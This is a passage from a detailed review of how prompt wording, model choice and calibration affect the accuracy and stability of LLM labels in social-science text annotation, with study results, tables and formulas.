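| Complaints | 4.8 | 14.6 | 7.4 | 27.1 |
| Vaccine stance | 6.9 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 5.5 |
| Bragging | 3.2 | 25.0 | 9.1 | 10.5 |
| Rumour replies | 1.5 | 15.6 | 11.8 | 9.3 |
| Sarcasm | 11.4 | 22.8 | 14.9 | 18.4 |
| Offensive language | 2.5 | 13.8 | 9.8 | 17.5 |

Moving the instruction changed accuracy by an average of 5 points for GPT-3.5 and 16 points for LLaMA-OA. These changes are unlikely to be noise, because when Mu and colleagues ran one prompt five times on the complaints data, LLaMA-OA's output was identical every time and GPT-3.5's was about 99% the same. No position was generally better. Putting the instruction first helped LLaMA-OA on every task except rumour replies, but it helped GPT-3.5 on only three of the six tasks.

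The results for category names are harder to interpret because near-synonyms slightly change the task. LLaMA-OA's accuracy fell from 80% with "complaint" to 55% with "discontent", but a tweet can express discontent without complaining about anything in particular.

Lengthening the prompt with descriptions of the task and the labels had mixed effects. It gave GPT-3.5 its best accuracy on four of the six tasks. For LLaMA-OA, it raised accuracy on vaccine stance from 64% to 74% but lowered it on complaints from 80% to 65%. On bragging, it raised LLaMA-OA's accuracy from 83% to 88% but lowered its macro-F1 from 0.63 to 0.48. About 88% of the tweets in that dataset are not bragging, so the model was probably labeling nearly every tweet "not bragging".

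Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways*, varied the prompt more systematically. They combined four choices: whether to define the categories, whether to request a label or numerical scores, whether to request an explanation, and whether to use full or concise wording. This gave 16 prompts per task, except for sentiment, which had eight because its prompts never included definitions. They tested the prompts on GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 (a forerunner of Gemini) and the small open model Falcon-7B. The tasks were to label toxic comments, the sentiment of film reviews on a five-step scale, replies to rumours, and the framing of news headlines.

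Of the prompt variations here, the concise prompts come closest to a surface change. GPT-3 shortened the originals by about half, and the researchers checked that no information had been lost. The shorter wording lowered the accuracy of all three models by 4 to 8 points on toxicity but raised it by 3 to 4 points on sentiment. The differences between models were much larger. Averaged over all prompts, accuracy on toxicity was 82% for PaLM 2, 71% for GPT-3.5 and 28% for Falcon.

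Asking for an explanation had bigger effects, and they differed by model. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 46% to 36% on sentiment and from 67% to 55% on headlines, but rose from 60% to 64% on rumour replies. PaLM 2's accuracy on sentiment rose from 50% to 56%. The mix of labels changed even more than the accuracy. GPT-3.5 labelled 20% of the film reviews neutral when asked only for a label and 54% when also asked for an explanation. Human coders labelled 18% of them neutral. Anyone using these labels to study how divided reviewers are would reach very different conclusions depending on whether the prompt asked for an explanation.

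The toxicity prompts that requested an explanation did not test chain-of-thought prompting, because they instructed the model to give its answer on the first line and its explanation on the second, so the label came before any reasoning. Falcon still labelled 92% of the comments toxic with the request for an explanation, compared with 78% without it. (Human coders had marked 17% as toxic.) The request itself must have changed the labels. It also contradicted the previous sentence of the prompt, which instructed the model to respond only with yes or no.

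Atreja and colleagues calculated accuracy only from replies that contained a usable label, which weakens the figures because two prompts may be scored on different sets of texts. With category definitions in the prompt, PaLM 2 gave a usable label for less than 1% of the headlines, so its accuracy of 76% with those prompts is based on about ten headlines per prompt.

All these models are now several generations old. *What's in a Prompt?* (Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the experiment, added GPT-4o and reached similar conclusions. Asking for numerical scores lowered the accuracy of every model, and asking for an explanation could still change the distribution of labels considerably.

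### Sixty-four prompts for fourteen political science tasks

Nakamura and colleagues tested newer models on a wider range of research questions. For each of 14 published studies, they drew 100 texts from the study's material and turned one of its concepts into a yes-or-no question. The questions included whether a campaign message was negative and whether a speaker at an Indian village assembly was talking about the allocation of funds.

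The three researchers, all doctoral students with training in political science, also labelled the texts. They used the same written instructions as the models and did not discuss difficult cases. Krippendorff's alpha for their labels ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02, about chance level, for emotive rhetoric in parliament. Alpha was above 0.4 for seven tasks and below it for seven.

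The 64 prompts for each task covered every combination of the six components. The table shows the Gini impurity of each model's labels across these prompts, averaged over texts. An average of 0.037 means two randomly chosen prompts disagree on 3.7% of the texts.

| Model | Tasks with alpha above 0.4, humans agree | Tasks with alpha above 0.4, humans disagree | Tasks with alpha below 0.4, humans agree | Tasks with alpha below 0.4, humans disagree |
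|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.037 | 0.135 | 0.040 | 0.111 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.041 | 0.165 | 0.055 | 0.177 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.053 | 0.161 | 0.056 | 0.131 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 0.058 | 0.157 | 0.071 | 0.132 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 0.072 | 0.137 | 0.095 | 0.196 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.084 | 0.181 | 0.108 | 0.235 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.186 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.190 |

Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B are about the same size and came out within four months of one another in 2024. In the tasks with higher agreement, their sensitivity scores on texts that all three humans labelled alike were 0.186, 0.084 and 0.053. Size and release date can hardly explain so wide a gap, so this is some of the better evidence that model families differ in sensitivity, presumably because their developers trained them differently.

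With the full prompt, every model except Mistral reached an average alpha of between 0.47 and 0.64 with the human coders on these tasks, while the humans reached 0.61 with one another. Qwen's stability therefore wasn't merely the result of giving nearly every text the same answer, because its agreement with the humans would then have been no better than chance.

Model size had a smaller effect within families. The larger model was more stable in seven of the table's eight comparisons between two models of the same family (four for Qwen and four for Gemma). The exception was Gemma on disputed texts in the tasks with higher human agreement.

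The researchers also ran the same prompt ten times at a temperature of 1. Gemma 3-27B changed its label at least once on only 1% of the texts that humans agreed on and 2% of those they disputed. Both Qwen models were similarly steady, except that the larger one changed its label on 6% of disputed texts. The variation in these three models' labels across the 64 prompts must therefore come almost entirely from the prompts. GPT-OSS-20B changed its label on 11% of agreed texts and 41% of disputed ones, and Llama 3.1-8B on 13% and 31%, so some of their apparent prompt sensitivity may be run-to-run variation.

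To see which components mattered, Nakamura and colleagues estimated how much each one changed the average agreement between a model's label and the three human labels, within the same studies and models:

| Component added to the prompt | Change in agreement with humans |
|---|---|
| Classification rules | +0.031 |
| Label wording | +0.016 |
| Role | +0.013 |
| Step-by-step cue | +0.006 |
| Definition of the topic | +0.006 |
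| Description of the study and data | +0.003 |

Rules raised agreement with humans by about 3 percentage points, and the step-by-step cue raised it by about half a point. If the effects are additive, a prompt with all six components gains 7.5 points over one with none. These coefficients don't measure stability, because a component could raise agreement and still leave the labels just as sensitive to the rest of the prompt. The cue's coefficient is also a poor estimate of what reasoning can do, because an instruction to answer only Yes or No followed the cue.

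The 64 prompts were tested only on the seven open-weight models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. The GPT-5 and Claude models in the main study labelled every text with a single prompt, so their sensitivity to these components is unknown. Çelebi and Penczynski's codebook experiment, which also varies reasoning, provides some evidence about a newer GPT model.

### How changed labels become wrong conclusions

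Even a few changed labels can distort a comparison if they fall more heavily on one of the groups being compared, though they may not matter if they are scattered at random. Suppose that 40% of the sentences in both Conservative and Labour manifestos take a right-wing economic position. If a model misses one in ten of these in the Labour manifestos and none in the Conservative ones, it will report 36% and 40%. With enough sentences, that difference will be statistically significant, although the model labelled 98% of the sentences correctly. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, make the general point that when labelling errors are related to the variables under study, they bias the results even if the average error is small.

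In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science and wrote 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, such as the one about manifestos. Eighteen models labelled the texts with five to seven prompts per task. About a third of the prompts were paraphrases the researchers had generated, and nearly 90% were zero-shot. For each hypothesis, the researchers ran the same regression on the human labels and the model's labels and compared the conclusions.

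Their measure of risk combines three rates. Type I is the share of hypotheses with no real difference for which the model's labels produce one. Type II is the share of real differences that the labels miss, and Type S is the share for which they produce a significant difference in the wrong direction:

risk = (Type I + Type II + Type S) / 2

For GPT-4o the three rates were 26%, 32% and 4%, for a risk of 31%. The best models from the other families were very close, at 31.5% for Qwen2.5-32B, 31.6% for Llama-3.1-70B and 33.2% for Gemma-3-27B. Size made a much bigger difference than family. The 1-billion-parameter versions of Llama and Gemma both had a risk of 50%, little better than the 53% from random labelling.

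The effect of prompt choice appears very small in one of their analyses and very large in another. In the first, they used a regression to predict which conclusions would be wrong. Differences between tasks accounted for 20.8% of the variation the regression explained, labelling performance (a weighted F1 score) for 7.7%, and the model for 2.5%. Whether the prompt included worked examples accounted for 0.1%, and whether it was detailed or brief for 0.01%. Most of the rest depended on whether a result was statistically significant and how close it was to the threshold.

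Prompt wording could still lead to wrong conclusions. The regression had no variable for which paraphrase the researchers used. It also held the F1 score constant, so if a bad prompt led to wrong conclusions by lowering performance, the regression would attribute that effect to F1 and not to the prompt, as Baumann and colleagues acknowledge. The regression explained only 15% of the variation, so wording could have substantial effects that it did not capture.

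The other analysis measured how often at least one combination of model and prompt would give a chosen wrong answer. Some combination produced a statistically significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference. Where there was a real difference, some combination hid it in 98% of cases and reversed it in 68%. Restricting the choice to the seven best models lowered the first two figures to about 70% and 68%, so barring weak models would limit deliberate manipulation without preventing it.

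The researchers describe this as choosing among "a handful of prompt paraphrases", but their figures also include the choice of model. With 18 models and at least five prompts, a dishonest researcher would have at least 90 attempts at the desired result. The abstract of Camuffo and colleagues also combines the effects of choices such as prompt phrasing and model selection, reporting shifts of 12 to 85 percentage points. Neither set of figures shows how much a researcher using a single model could change the results by rewording the prompt.

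### Human coders given reworded instructions

Human coders might also respond to changes in their instructions, but most work on prompt sensitivity has no human comparison. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) gave people and models the same variations in instructions. They sorted the variations in advance into neutral changes, which they expected to have little effect on people, and sensitive changes, which they expected to have more. Neutral changes included typing errors, capital letters, punctuation, synonyms and label order. Sensitive changes included different label sets, added definitions, a request for a justification, and emotional appeals such as telling the coder to respond fast.

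Five open-weight models rated texts for offensiveness, politeness, irony and emotion. Each model answered every combination of text and prompt 100 times, which gives a distribution of labels instead of a single one. The researchers compared the distribution P under the original prompt with the distribution Q under a changed prompt by means of the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD = H(M) − ½ × [H(P) + H(Q)]

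Here M is the average of the two distributions and H is entropy. If a prompt change lowers the share of "offensive" answers from 80% to 60% in a two-label task, the divergence is about 0.03 (with base-2 logarithms). The measure therefore detects shifts that don't change the most common label. If every answer changes from "offensive" to "not offensive", the divergence is 1.

Overall, the sensitive changes affected the models more than the neutral ones did, and new label sets had the largest effect. Among the neutral changes, reordering the labels had a surprisingly large effect, and typing errors or capitals in the labels also changed the answers. Llama 3.3 70B was the most stable model on all four tasks, and Mixtral came second on all but politeness. Errica's team also found Llama 3 70B more stable than Mixtral, but the Llama model was the larger one in both experiments.

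To test people, the researchers used about a tenth of the offensiveness and emotion texts and five prompts per task. Ten people labelled each text under each prompt, and nobody saw more than one version of the instructions for a task. People's answers also shifted when the label set or its format changed, but typing errors and a reversed label order affected people less than they affected the models.

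Besides the original prompt, Li and colleagues chose the variants in each category that had affected the models most and least. This probably makes models look more sensitive compared with people. However, with only ten answers per text, chance differences between the answer distributions would make people look more sensitive than they are. The finding about typing errors and label order is still plausible, since neither gives a careful reader a reason to change an answer.

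A changed label set is a reason to classify a text differently. Someone who can choose only between "offensive" and "not offensive" has to put a mildly rude comment under one of the two, and will probably treat it differently when "slightly offensive" is available. A model that shifts its answers in this situation is doing what human coders do, so counting the shift as a defect would hold the model to a standard that people do not meet.

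### Model error or ambiguous texts

An individual text's label may be unstable because the model is weak, or because the text and the coding rule allow more than one answer. In the 64-prompt experiment, six of the seven models were significantly more sensitive to the prompt on texts the human coders disagreed on. For Qwen2.5-14B, the Gini impurity was more than three times as high on these texts as on the others.

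Models also tend to disagree with one another about these texts. In the tasks with higher human agreement, the average Gini impurity across the 13 models in the main study, which all used the same prompt, was 0.075 where the humans were unanimous and 0.250 where they were split. Even specialists disagreed more often about the texts that divided the models. On two of the tasks, Nakamura and colleagues asked political scientists who work on the subject to label 20 texts each. They agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts where the models agreed, and 60% of the time on texts where the models were most divided.

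In one disputed text, a delegate of the Maldives tells the United Nations that environmental decline threatens "the very survival of our people". The task is to decide whether the speaker treats climate change as a security issue, which depends on whether a threat to a nation's existence is enough. In the task on emotive rhetoric, a British minister praises a colleague's long campaign for her local hospital, which could be emotive language or ordinary parliamentary courtesy. The researchers tested whether general features such as rare words, negation or hedging predicted disagreement, and found little evidence that they did. These texts are hard to code because it is unclear how a particular rule applies to them.

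Ambiguity cannot explain all of the models' instability. In the seven tasks with higher human agreement, the three coders were unanimous on 565 texts and split on 135. Multiplying these counts by the Gini scores gives each group's contribution to a model's instability. The unanimous texts accounted for about half of the instability in GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen2.5-14B, about two-thirds in Llama 3.1-8B, and about four-fifths in Mistral 7B.

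Three coders can agree on a label even when a text is ambiguous. If each were equally likely to say yes or no to such a text, all three would still agree a quarter of the time. Some of the instability on undisputed texts therefore probably comes from ambiguity that the coders missed. On the other hand, many texts have nothing to do with the concept in question, so people and models reject them easily under any prompt. This alone would make undisputed texts look more stable. Mistral's labels, however, were about as unstable on undisputed texts as on disputed ones, which neither point explains and which suggests that Mistral is a weak model.

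The researchers revised the codebook for a task on whether advice to American presidents concerned an adversary's domestic politics, adding sharper definitions, explicit inclusions and exclusions, and guidance for mixed cases. Krippendorff's alpha among the three humans rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed more closely with the humans, and several reached 0.54 to 0.64. Much of the earlier disagreement had evidently come from the instructions. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B got worse, perhaps because the longer rules were too complex for them. The researchers did not test rewordings of the revised codebook, so it is not known whether the clearer rules also made each model less sensitive to the prompt.

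Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2025), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, tested how consistently GPT-3.5 performed 12 labelling tasks when the prompt was paraphrased. They treated each paraphrase as if it were a separate human coder and calculated Krippendorff's alpha across the paraphrases. They kept the instruction about the output format fixed and used a paraphrasing program to produce versions increasingly different from the original. When they repeated the original prompt, alpha was above 0.8 for most tasks. With paraphrases it fell, and on some tasks it fell quickly even though many of the low-scoring prompts kept the original meaning.

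One of the four least stable tasks was to guess from a short profile whether an American had voted for Biden or Trump, after the researchers removed the person's party and political outlook. A newer OpenAI model was more stable than GPT-3.5 on the other three tasks, but not on this one, where it could not recover the missing information.

Barrie and colleagues suggest comparing models to find out why labels are unstable. If labels are unstable in every model, the cause is probably the prompt, the data or the concept, but if they are unstable in only one, the cause is probably that model. On British party manifestos, a small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, with 8 billion parameters, became unstable much faster than GPT-4o as the paraphrases moved further from the original prompt. By this rule, the task was workable and the instability probably came from the smaller model.

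Baumann and colleagues found no significant relationship between how well human coders agreed on a task and how often the models' labels led to wrong conclusions. Ambiguity may still drive the errors, because where several people had labelled a text, the researchers removed it if they disagreed, so the most ambiguous of these texts were gone before the comparison. The models' labels still led to many wrong conclusions on the remaining texts. In many of the tasks, only one person had labelled each text, so this filter could not remove anything.

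Labels that stay the same across prompts can still be wrong. In the experiment by Mu and colleagues, GPT-3.5 misclassified 475 of 1,114 rumour replies under all three sets of category names. When the researchers read through errors of this kind, they found that some were due to incorrect or debatable human labels. For those tweets, the model's consistent answer may have been right.

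## Why wording matters: evidence from label probabilities and model internals

One wording of a prompt can produce "positive" and another "negative" for the same text, and the text's ambiguity alone does not explain why. Researchers have looked for the cause in the model's preference for certain label words, missing information in the prompt, the network's internal values, and the model's training and size. Much of this work needs label probabilities or internal values, so it mostly covers downloadable models and early versions of GPT.

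### Label bias

A model may favour one label before it is given the text. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found such a bias in GPT-3, a base model from 2020. When GPT-3 sorted DBPedia texts by topic without worked examples, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the dataset has equal numbers of texts in each category. It also tended to choose a category more often if the category's name was common on the web (a correlation of 0.67).

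This may be one reason why renaming "complaint" changed the results so much in the experiment by Mu and colleagues. Other parts of the prompt can also shift the balance between labels. For example, "positive" may be a more or less natural continuation than "negative", depending on the cue before it.

Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction, contextual calibration, that estimates the bias by giving the model a prompt with no real text in it. For a film review, it works like this:

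1. Run the prompt with an empty string in place of the review. Suppose "positive" gets 0.7 and "negative" gets 0.3, after rescaling the two probabilities to add up to 1.
2. Run the prompt with the review. Suppose "positive" gets 0.6 and "negative" gets 0.4.
3. Divide each probability from step 2 by the one from step 1: 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.86 and 0.4 / 0.3 = 1.33.
4. Rescale the results to add up to 1, which gives about 0.39 for "positive" and 0.61 for "negative".

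The label changes from "positive" to "negative". This makes sense because the review lowered the probability of "positive" from 0.7 to 0.6, which is evidence against that label.

The same arithmetic shows how label bias can cause prompt sensitivity. Suppose that with a reworded prompt, the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.4 for the empty string and 0.3 for the review. Without calibration, the model labels the review "positive" under the first wording and "negative" under the second. With calibration, "positive" gets 0.39 under both wordings, so they differ only in their label bias.

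The table shows the zero-shot classification accuracy of the 2.7-billion- and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 before and after calibration. AG News consists of news articles in four categories: world, sports, business, and science and technology.

| Dataset | 2.7B, before | 2.7B, after | 175B, before | 175B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 44.7% | 63.2% | 43.9% | 73.9% |
| TREC | 31.0% | 38.8% | 47.4% | 57.4% |
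| CB | 44.6% | 50.0% | 30.4% | 48.2% |
| RTE | 44.8% | 49.5% | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| SST-2 | 57.2% | 71.4% | 71.6% | 75.8% |
| DBPedia | 36.0% | 38.7% | 22.0% | 59.7% |

Before calibration, the larger model was less accurate than the smaller one on AG News, CB and DBPedia. After calibration, this was true only on CB. Label bias can therefore distort comparisons between models as well as between prompts.

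The table uses one prompt format per dataset, so it does not show whether calibration reduces sensitivity to wording. Zhao and colleagues tested this with 15 prompt formats for SST-2. Calibration raised the average and worst accuracy and reduced variation between formats. However, these prompts contained worked examples, which create their own biases. GPT-3 tended to predict labels that were frequent among the examples or appeared near the end of the prompt. In one case, swapping the order of two examples lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%.

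Calibration also depends on finding a truly neutral input. On AG News without worked examples, accuracy was 48.5% without calibration, 57% with "abc" as the neutral input, and 64.5% with "N/A". Combining three inputs gave the best accuracy, 66.5%. *RBCorr* (2026) explains that this amounts to dividing by the average of the three sets of probabilities.

This correction is harder to apply to tasks with two texts. According to *Batch Calibration* (2023), if "N/A" stands in for both the question and the answer, the model may treat the second as following from the first because they are identical. The supposedly neutral input then favours "entailment", and the correction adds a bias of its own. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) instead uses random words from the dataset's texts, which keeps the vocabulary realistic without forming a meaningful text. *Are LLMs Positionally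 Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) still uses the original method, applying it separately to each order in which a prompt lists the labels.

Even with a perfect neutral input, calibration removes only a bias that affects every text equally. If a new wording changes how the model interprets a particular review, dividing by a constant will not undo that change.

### Prompts that leave out the task

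Pecher and colleagues argue that much of the sensitivity reported in published work comes from underspecified prompts, which omit the task description, the possible labels or both. Many calibration experiments, including those of Zhao and colleagues, used such prompts.

To test the idea, they compared ten minimal prompts with ten instruction prompts for each dataset. For news articles, a minimal prompt might follow the text with "This topic is about", while an instruction prompt asks for the topic and lists the four options. The classification datasets were SST-2, AG News and ISEAR, a set of texts that each express one of seven emotions. Four multiple-choice datasets served as an intermediate case because even their minimal prompts contain the answer options. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-3.1-8B, LLaMA-3.2-3B, LLaMA-2-13B, Qwen-3-4B and Gemma-3-4B.

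Instruction prompts often gave higher average accuracy and less variation than minimal prompts. The contrast was clearest on the multiple-choice questions, where accuracy varied on average by 2 to 3 percentage points with instruction prompts and 20 to 30 points with minimal ones. The main benefit there was stability, since average accuracy rose by only about 3 points.

Minimal prompts often did no better than chance when scored on the written output instead of label probabilities, which is unsurprising because they do not ask for a label.

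#### Label probabilities as a warning sign

With minimal prompts, LLaMA-3.1-8B assigned probabilities between about 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³¹ to the label words. Pecher and colleagues suggest that a classification based on such small values is more or less random. Instruction prompts usually produced much higher label probabilities.

They then compared each prompt's average label probability with its accuracy. The correlation was 0.757 for LLaMA-3.1-8B, 0.532 for LLaMA-3.2-3B and 0.337 for LLaMA-2-13B. Squaring these correlations shows that a linear relationship with label probability accounts for 57%, 28% and 11% of the variation in accuracy, respectively. Label probability is a useful indicator of accuracy for LLaMA-3.1-8B but a poor one for LLaMA-2-13B, so the researchers' statement that prompts with higher label probabilities always perform better is too strong.

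Even tiny label probabilities can be informative. If "positive" gets 0.00002 and "negative" gets 0.00001, "positive" is still twice as likely, and that ratio may reflect the review. LLaMA-3.2-3B reached high accuracy on SST-2 despite low label probabilities.

#### Where fuller instructions did worse

On AG News, instruction prompts did worse than minimal prompts for all the models. On the other two classification datasets, they also did worse in some settings with LLaMA-3.2-3B and LLaMA-2-13B, and their results sometimes varied more. Most of the cases where instruction prompts did worse involved base models. With instruction-tuned models, worked examples or calibration, instruction prompts were almost always better, except on AG News.

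Pecher and colleagues suggest that AG News may have peculiarities, or that models may have seen the test data during training. The prompts could also be partly responsible. They call each news article a "sentence", and one of the ten puts the heading "Topic:" before the article as well as before the answer. "World" is also an odd answer to a question about an article's topic unless the prompt explains that it means international news. The instruction prompts are better specified than the minimal ones, but none of them defines its labels.

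The two sets of prompts differ in layout as well as in the amount of information. Minimal prompts for classification put the text first, whereas instruction prompts put it after the instruction. Mu and colleagues found that the position of an instruction alone could change accuracy considerably, so layout may explain some of the difference that Pecher and colleagues attribute to underspecification.

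#### Worked examples, calibration and "unknown" tokens

Of the remedies the experiment also compared, adding two worked examples per category gave the most consistent gains in accuracy and stability, particularly in instruction-tuned models. Calibration with an empty string was nearly as good. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, it was up to 1.5 points better than worked examples on SST-2 but 8 points worse on AG News. Combining the two added little, which suggests that they correct largely the same problem. Worked examples show the model which words count as answers, and calibration compensates for the model's initial bias toward some of them.

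A third technique adds many copies of a placeholder for unknown words to the end of the prompt and combines the label probabilities at those positions. This often lowered accuracy, and with LLaMA-3.2-3B it sometimes fell below chance.

Instruction-tuned models had higher average accuracy than their base versions, by about 1 to 15 points with minimal prompts and 6 to 21 points with instruction prompts. The researchers consider it possible that the tuning data included some of the test texts, in which case part of this gain is not due to better instruction following.

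#### Probes of internal states

A model can encode the right label internally and still produce the wrong output. Researchers use probes to check for this. At each layer, the model represents a token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of these numbers. Researchers train it on one layer's hidden states for texts with known labels, then test it on new texts. If it does well, that layer contains information about the label in an easily accessible form.

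Pecher and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer and prompt. On SST-2 and AG News, the probes were about equally accurate with minimal and instruction prompts from the middle layers onwards. This is consistent with the models having picked up the relevant information but failing to turn it into a label when given minimal prompts. On ISEAR, the probes were more accurate with instruction prompts, and on the multiple-choice questions they were about 10 points more accurate. On these harder tasks, the minimal prompts seem to have affected the models' internal processing as well as their final output.

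The researchers call their method linear probing, but they used a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, which can also learn curved boundaries between categories. They chose it because a linear probe scored below chance in the later layers. They think these layers encode labels in a non-linear way, but a probe that finds no usable information should score around chance, so a lower score could also mean that something went wrong in fitting the probe. A more flexible probe, however, may learn to do part of the classification itself. Its success shows that the label can be recovered from the hidden state, but not that the model uses that information when it answers.

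Underspecification cannot explain all prompt sensitivity. Errica and colleagues reworded prompts that listed the categories, and the models still changed labels. Pecher and colleagues themselves say that instruction prompts alone do not solve the problem.

### How far apart two wordings are inside the model

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, try to explain sensitivity mathematically. They treat the model as a function that takes a hidden state h and returns the logarithm of the probability of a next token y. Two wordings of a prompt produce two hidden states, h₀ and h₁. If these are close together, a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve by a straight line, gives the change in log probability:

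log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

Here g is the gradient at h₀, a list of numbers showing how fast the log probability changes as each number in the hidden state changes. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum can never exceed the product of the two lists' lengths:

|g · (h₁ − h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

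If the product on the right were close to zero, the two wordings would have to give the token nearly the same probability. Liu and Chu calculated this product for 11 models of up to 4 billion parameters from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 series, mostly on multiple-choice questions with 12 prompt templates. In Llama 3.2-3B, the distance between the hidden states grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but the bound still rose.

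They contrast this with an image classifier whose layers mostly moved pictures of the same category closer together. In their account, language models instead spread equivalent prompts apart and therefore give them different probabilities.

However, a high upper bound does not prove that the outputs differ, because it only limits how large the difference can be. Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers and the gradient is (0.1, 0), so only the first number affects the log probability. If rewording changes the hidden state by (70, 0), the log probability rises by 7. If it changes the hidden state by (0, 70), the log probability stays the same, although the distance is still 70 and the bound is still 0.1 × 70 = 7. Even when one label's probability does change, the classification may not, because the other label's probability may rise or fall with it.

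The argument has two further problems. First, the straight-line approximation is reliable only for small distances, and 70 may not be small, so the true change could exceed the calculated bound. Liu and Chu acknowledge that the approximation may introduce errors. Second, the comparison with the image classifier is uneven. They rescaled the image representations to a length of 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart, whereas a distance of 70 is possible only without this rescaling. If hidden states get longer in later layers, the distance between them can grow even while their directions become more similar.

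Their other results offer some support for the idea. Within each model series, models with a higher average bound also scored higher on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. In most cases, typing errors moved the hidden state furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals or punctuation, and then by replacing words with synonyms. A typing error often splits a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens, which may be why such errors affected models more than people in Li and colleagues' study.

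Liu and Chu also replaced the hidden state from one wording with the one from another and let the model continue. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average difference in log probability fell from 2.49 to 1.66 when they did this a quarter of the way through the network, to 1.06 at the halfway point and to 0.73 at three quarters. The last figure corresponds to roughly a twofold difference in probability, compared with a twelvefold difference without the replacement. The experiment confirms that the effect of wording passes through these hidden states. But copying one prompt's hidden state into the other would bring the outputs closer under almost any theory, and a later replacement leaves fewer layers in which they can diverge again.

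Models' internal values have not proved useful for predicting which wording will do badly. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) trained a small network to pick the better of two paraphrases from the hidden states of Llama-2-7B, and it performed at about chance level. The probability the model assigned to a prompt's wording did not help either. When the researchers asked models which of two prompts would produce the better response, Llama-2-70B picked the best prompt over the worst 59% of the time, and the other three models were close to 50%.

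### Instruction tuning and model size

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) is the largest comparison of raw and tuned models. It covers ten GPT models, from the smallest GPT-3 to GPT-4, ten LLaMA models, and twelve models from BLOOM, an open research project. The raw models were base models, and the rest were instruction-tuned, many of them with human feedback on their answers.

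None of the five tasks was text classification. The models added numbers, solved anagrams, named the largest city within a given distance of another, answered multiple-choice science questions and transformed information, for example by rearranging a timetable. Each task had 15 prompts based on how people naturally phrase such requests. The researchers measured stability with two probabilities:

stability = ½ × [P(correct with another prompt | correct with the first) + P(not correct with another prompt | not correct with the first)]

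The rescaled result runs from 0 to 100. A model scores 100 if changing the prompt never affects whether its answer is right, and 0 if success with one prompt is unrelated to success with another.

Tuned models were generally more stable than raw ones, and stability also improved with size. The raw GPT-3 and LLaMA models were highly sensitive to wording even on addition, where the request is hardly ambiguous, and could solve some easy problems only with carefully chosen prompts. Stability improved much more in the GPT family than in LLaMA. Tuned models still had "pockets of variability", where some prompts worked noticeably better or worse at particular levels of difficulty.

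The GPT results cannot isolate the effect of tuning, because OpenAI changed several things between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The LLaMA and BLOOM results are more informative, since three LLaMA 2 models and six BLOOM models were available in both raw and tuned versions with the same original training. When they failed, raw models often gave no usable answer, while tuned models more often gave a plausible but wrong one. Some of the gain in stability may therefore come from answering in the expected form, which would also help in classification but would not make the models' judgements more consistent.

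#### Larger models that were no steadier

Cao and colleagues found that larger models were not more robust to paraphrasing. They tested models on open-ended requests like those users send to chatbots, using the original and ten hand-checked paraphrases of each request. GPT-4 compared the responses with its own to give each model a win rate. The best and worst columns use the best and worst version of each request, so the version chosen can differ from one request to the next.

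| Model | Average win rate | Worst version | Best version | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1, 2B | 15.3% | 4.4% | 36.6% | 11.8 |
| Gemma 1.1, 7B | 31.0% | 8.7% | 62.4% | 19.1 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 19.5% | 5.4% | 43.5% | 13.3 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 24.0% | 4.8% | 52.1% | 16.3 |
| Llama 2, 70B | 29.2% | 9.4% | 54.9% | 15.6 |

The larger models gave better responses on average, but their results varied more. Part of this may be a floor effect, because a small model that loses to GPT-4 under nearly every wording has little room to vary. The 45-point gap for Llama 2 70B compares the best and worst wordings chosen separately for each request, so it is not comparable with the spreads in classification experiments, which compare two prompts over a whole dataset. With only two versions per request, the gap would have been 16 points.

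In classification, the evidence on size is somewhat more favourable to larger models. In the 64-prompt experiment by Nakamura and colleagues, the larger of two Qwen or Gemma models was usually steadier. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) compares two Llama models (1 and 8 billion parameters) and two Qwen models (0.6 and 8 billion) in more detail. After further training, these models were tested on 11 datasets not used in that training, including inference and word-meaning tasks, with 5 to 15 templates per dataset.

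Sadrieh separates prompts that are bad in general from prompts that are bad only for certain texts:

interaction share = 1 − (gap between the best and worst template over the whole dataset) / (average gap between the best and worst template for each text)

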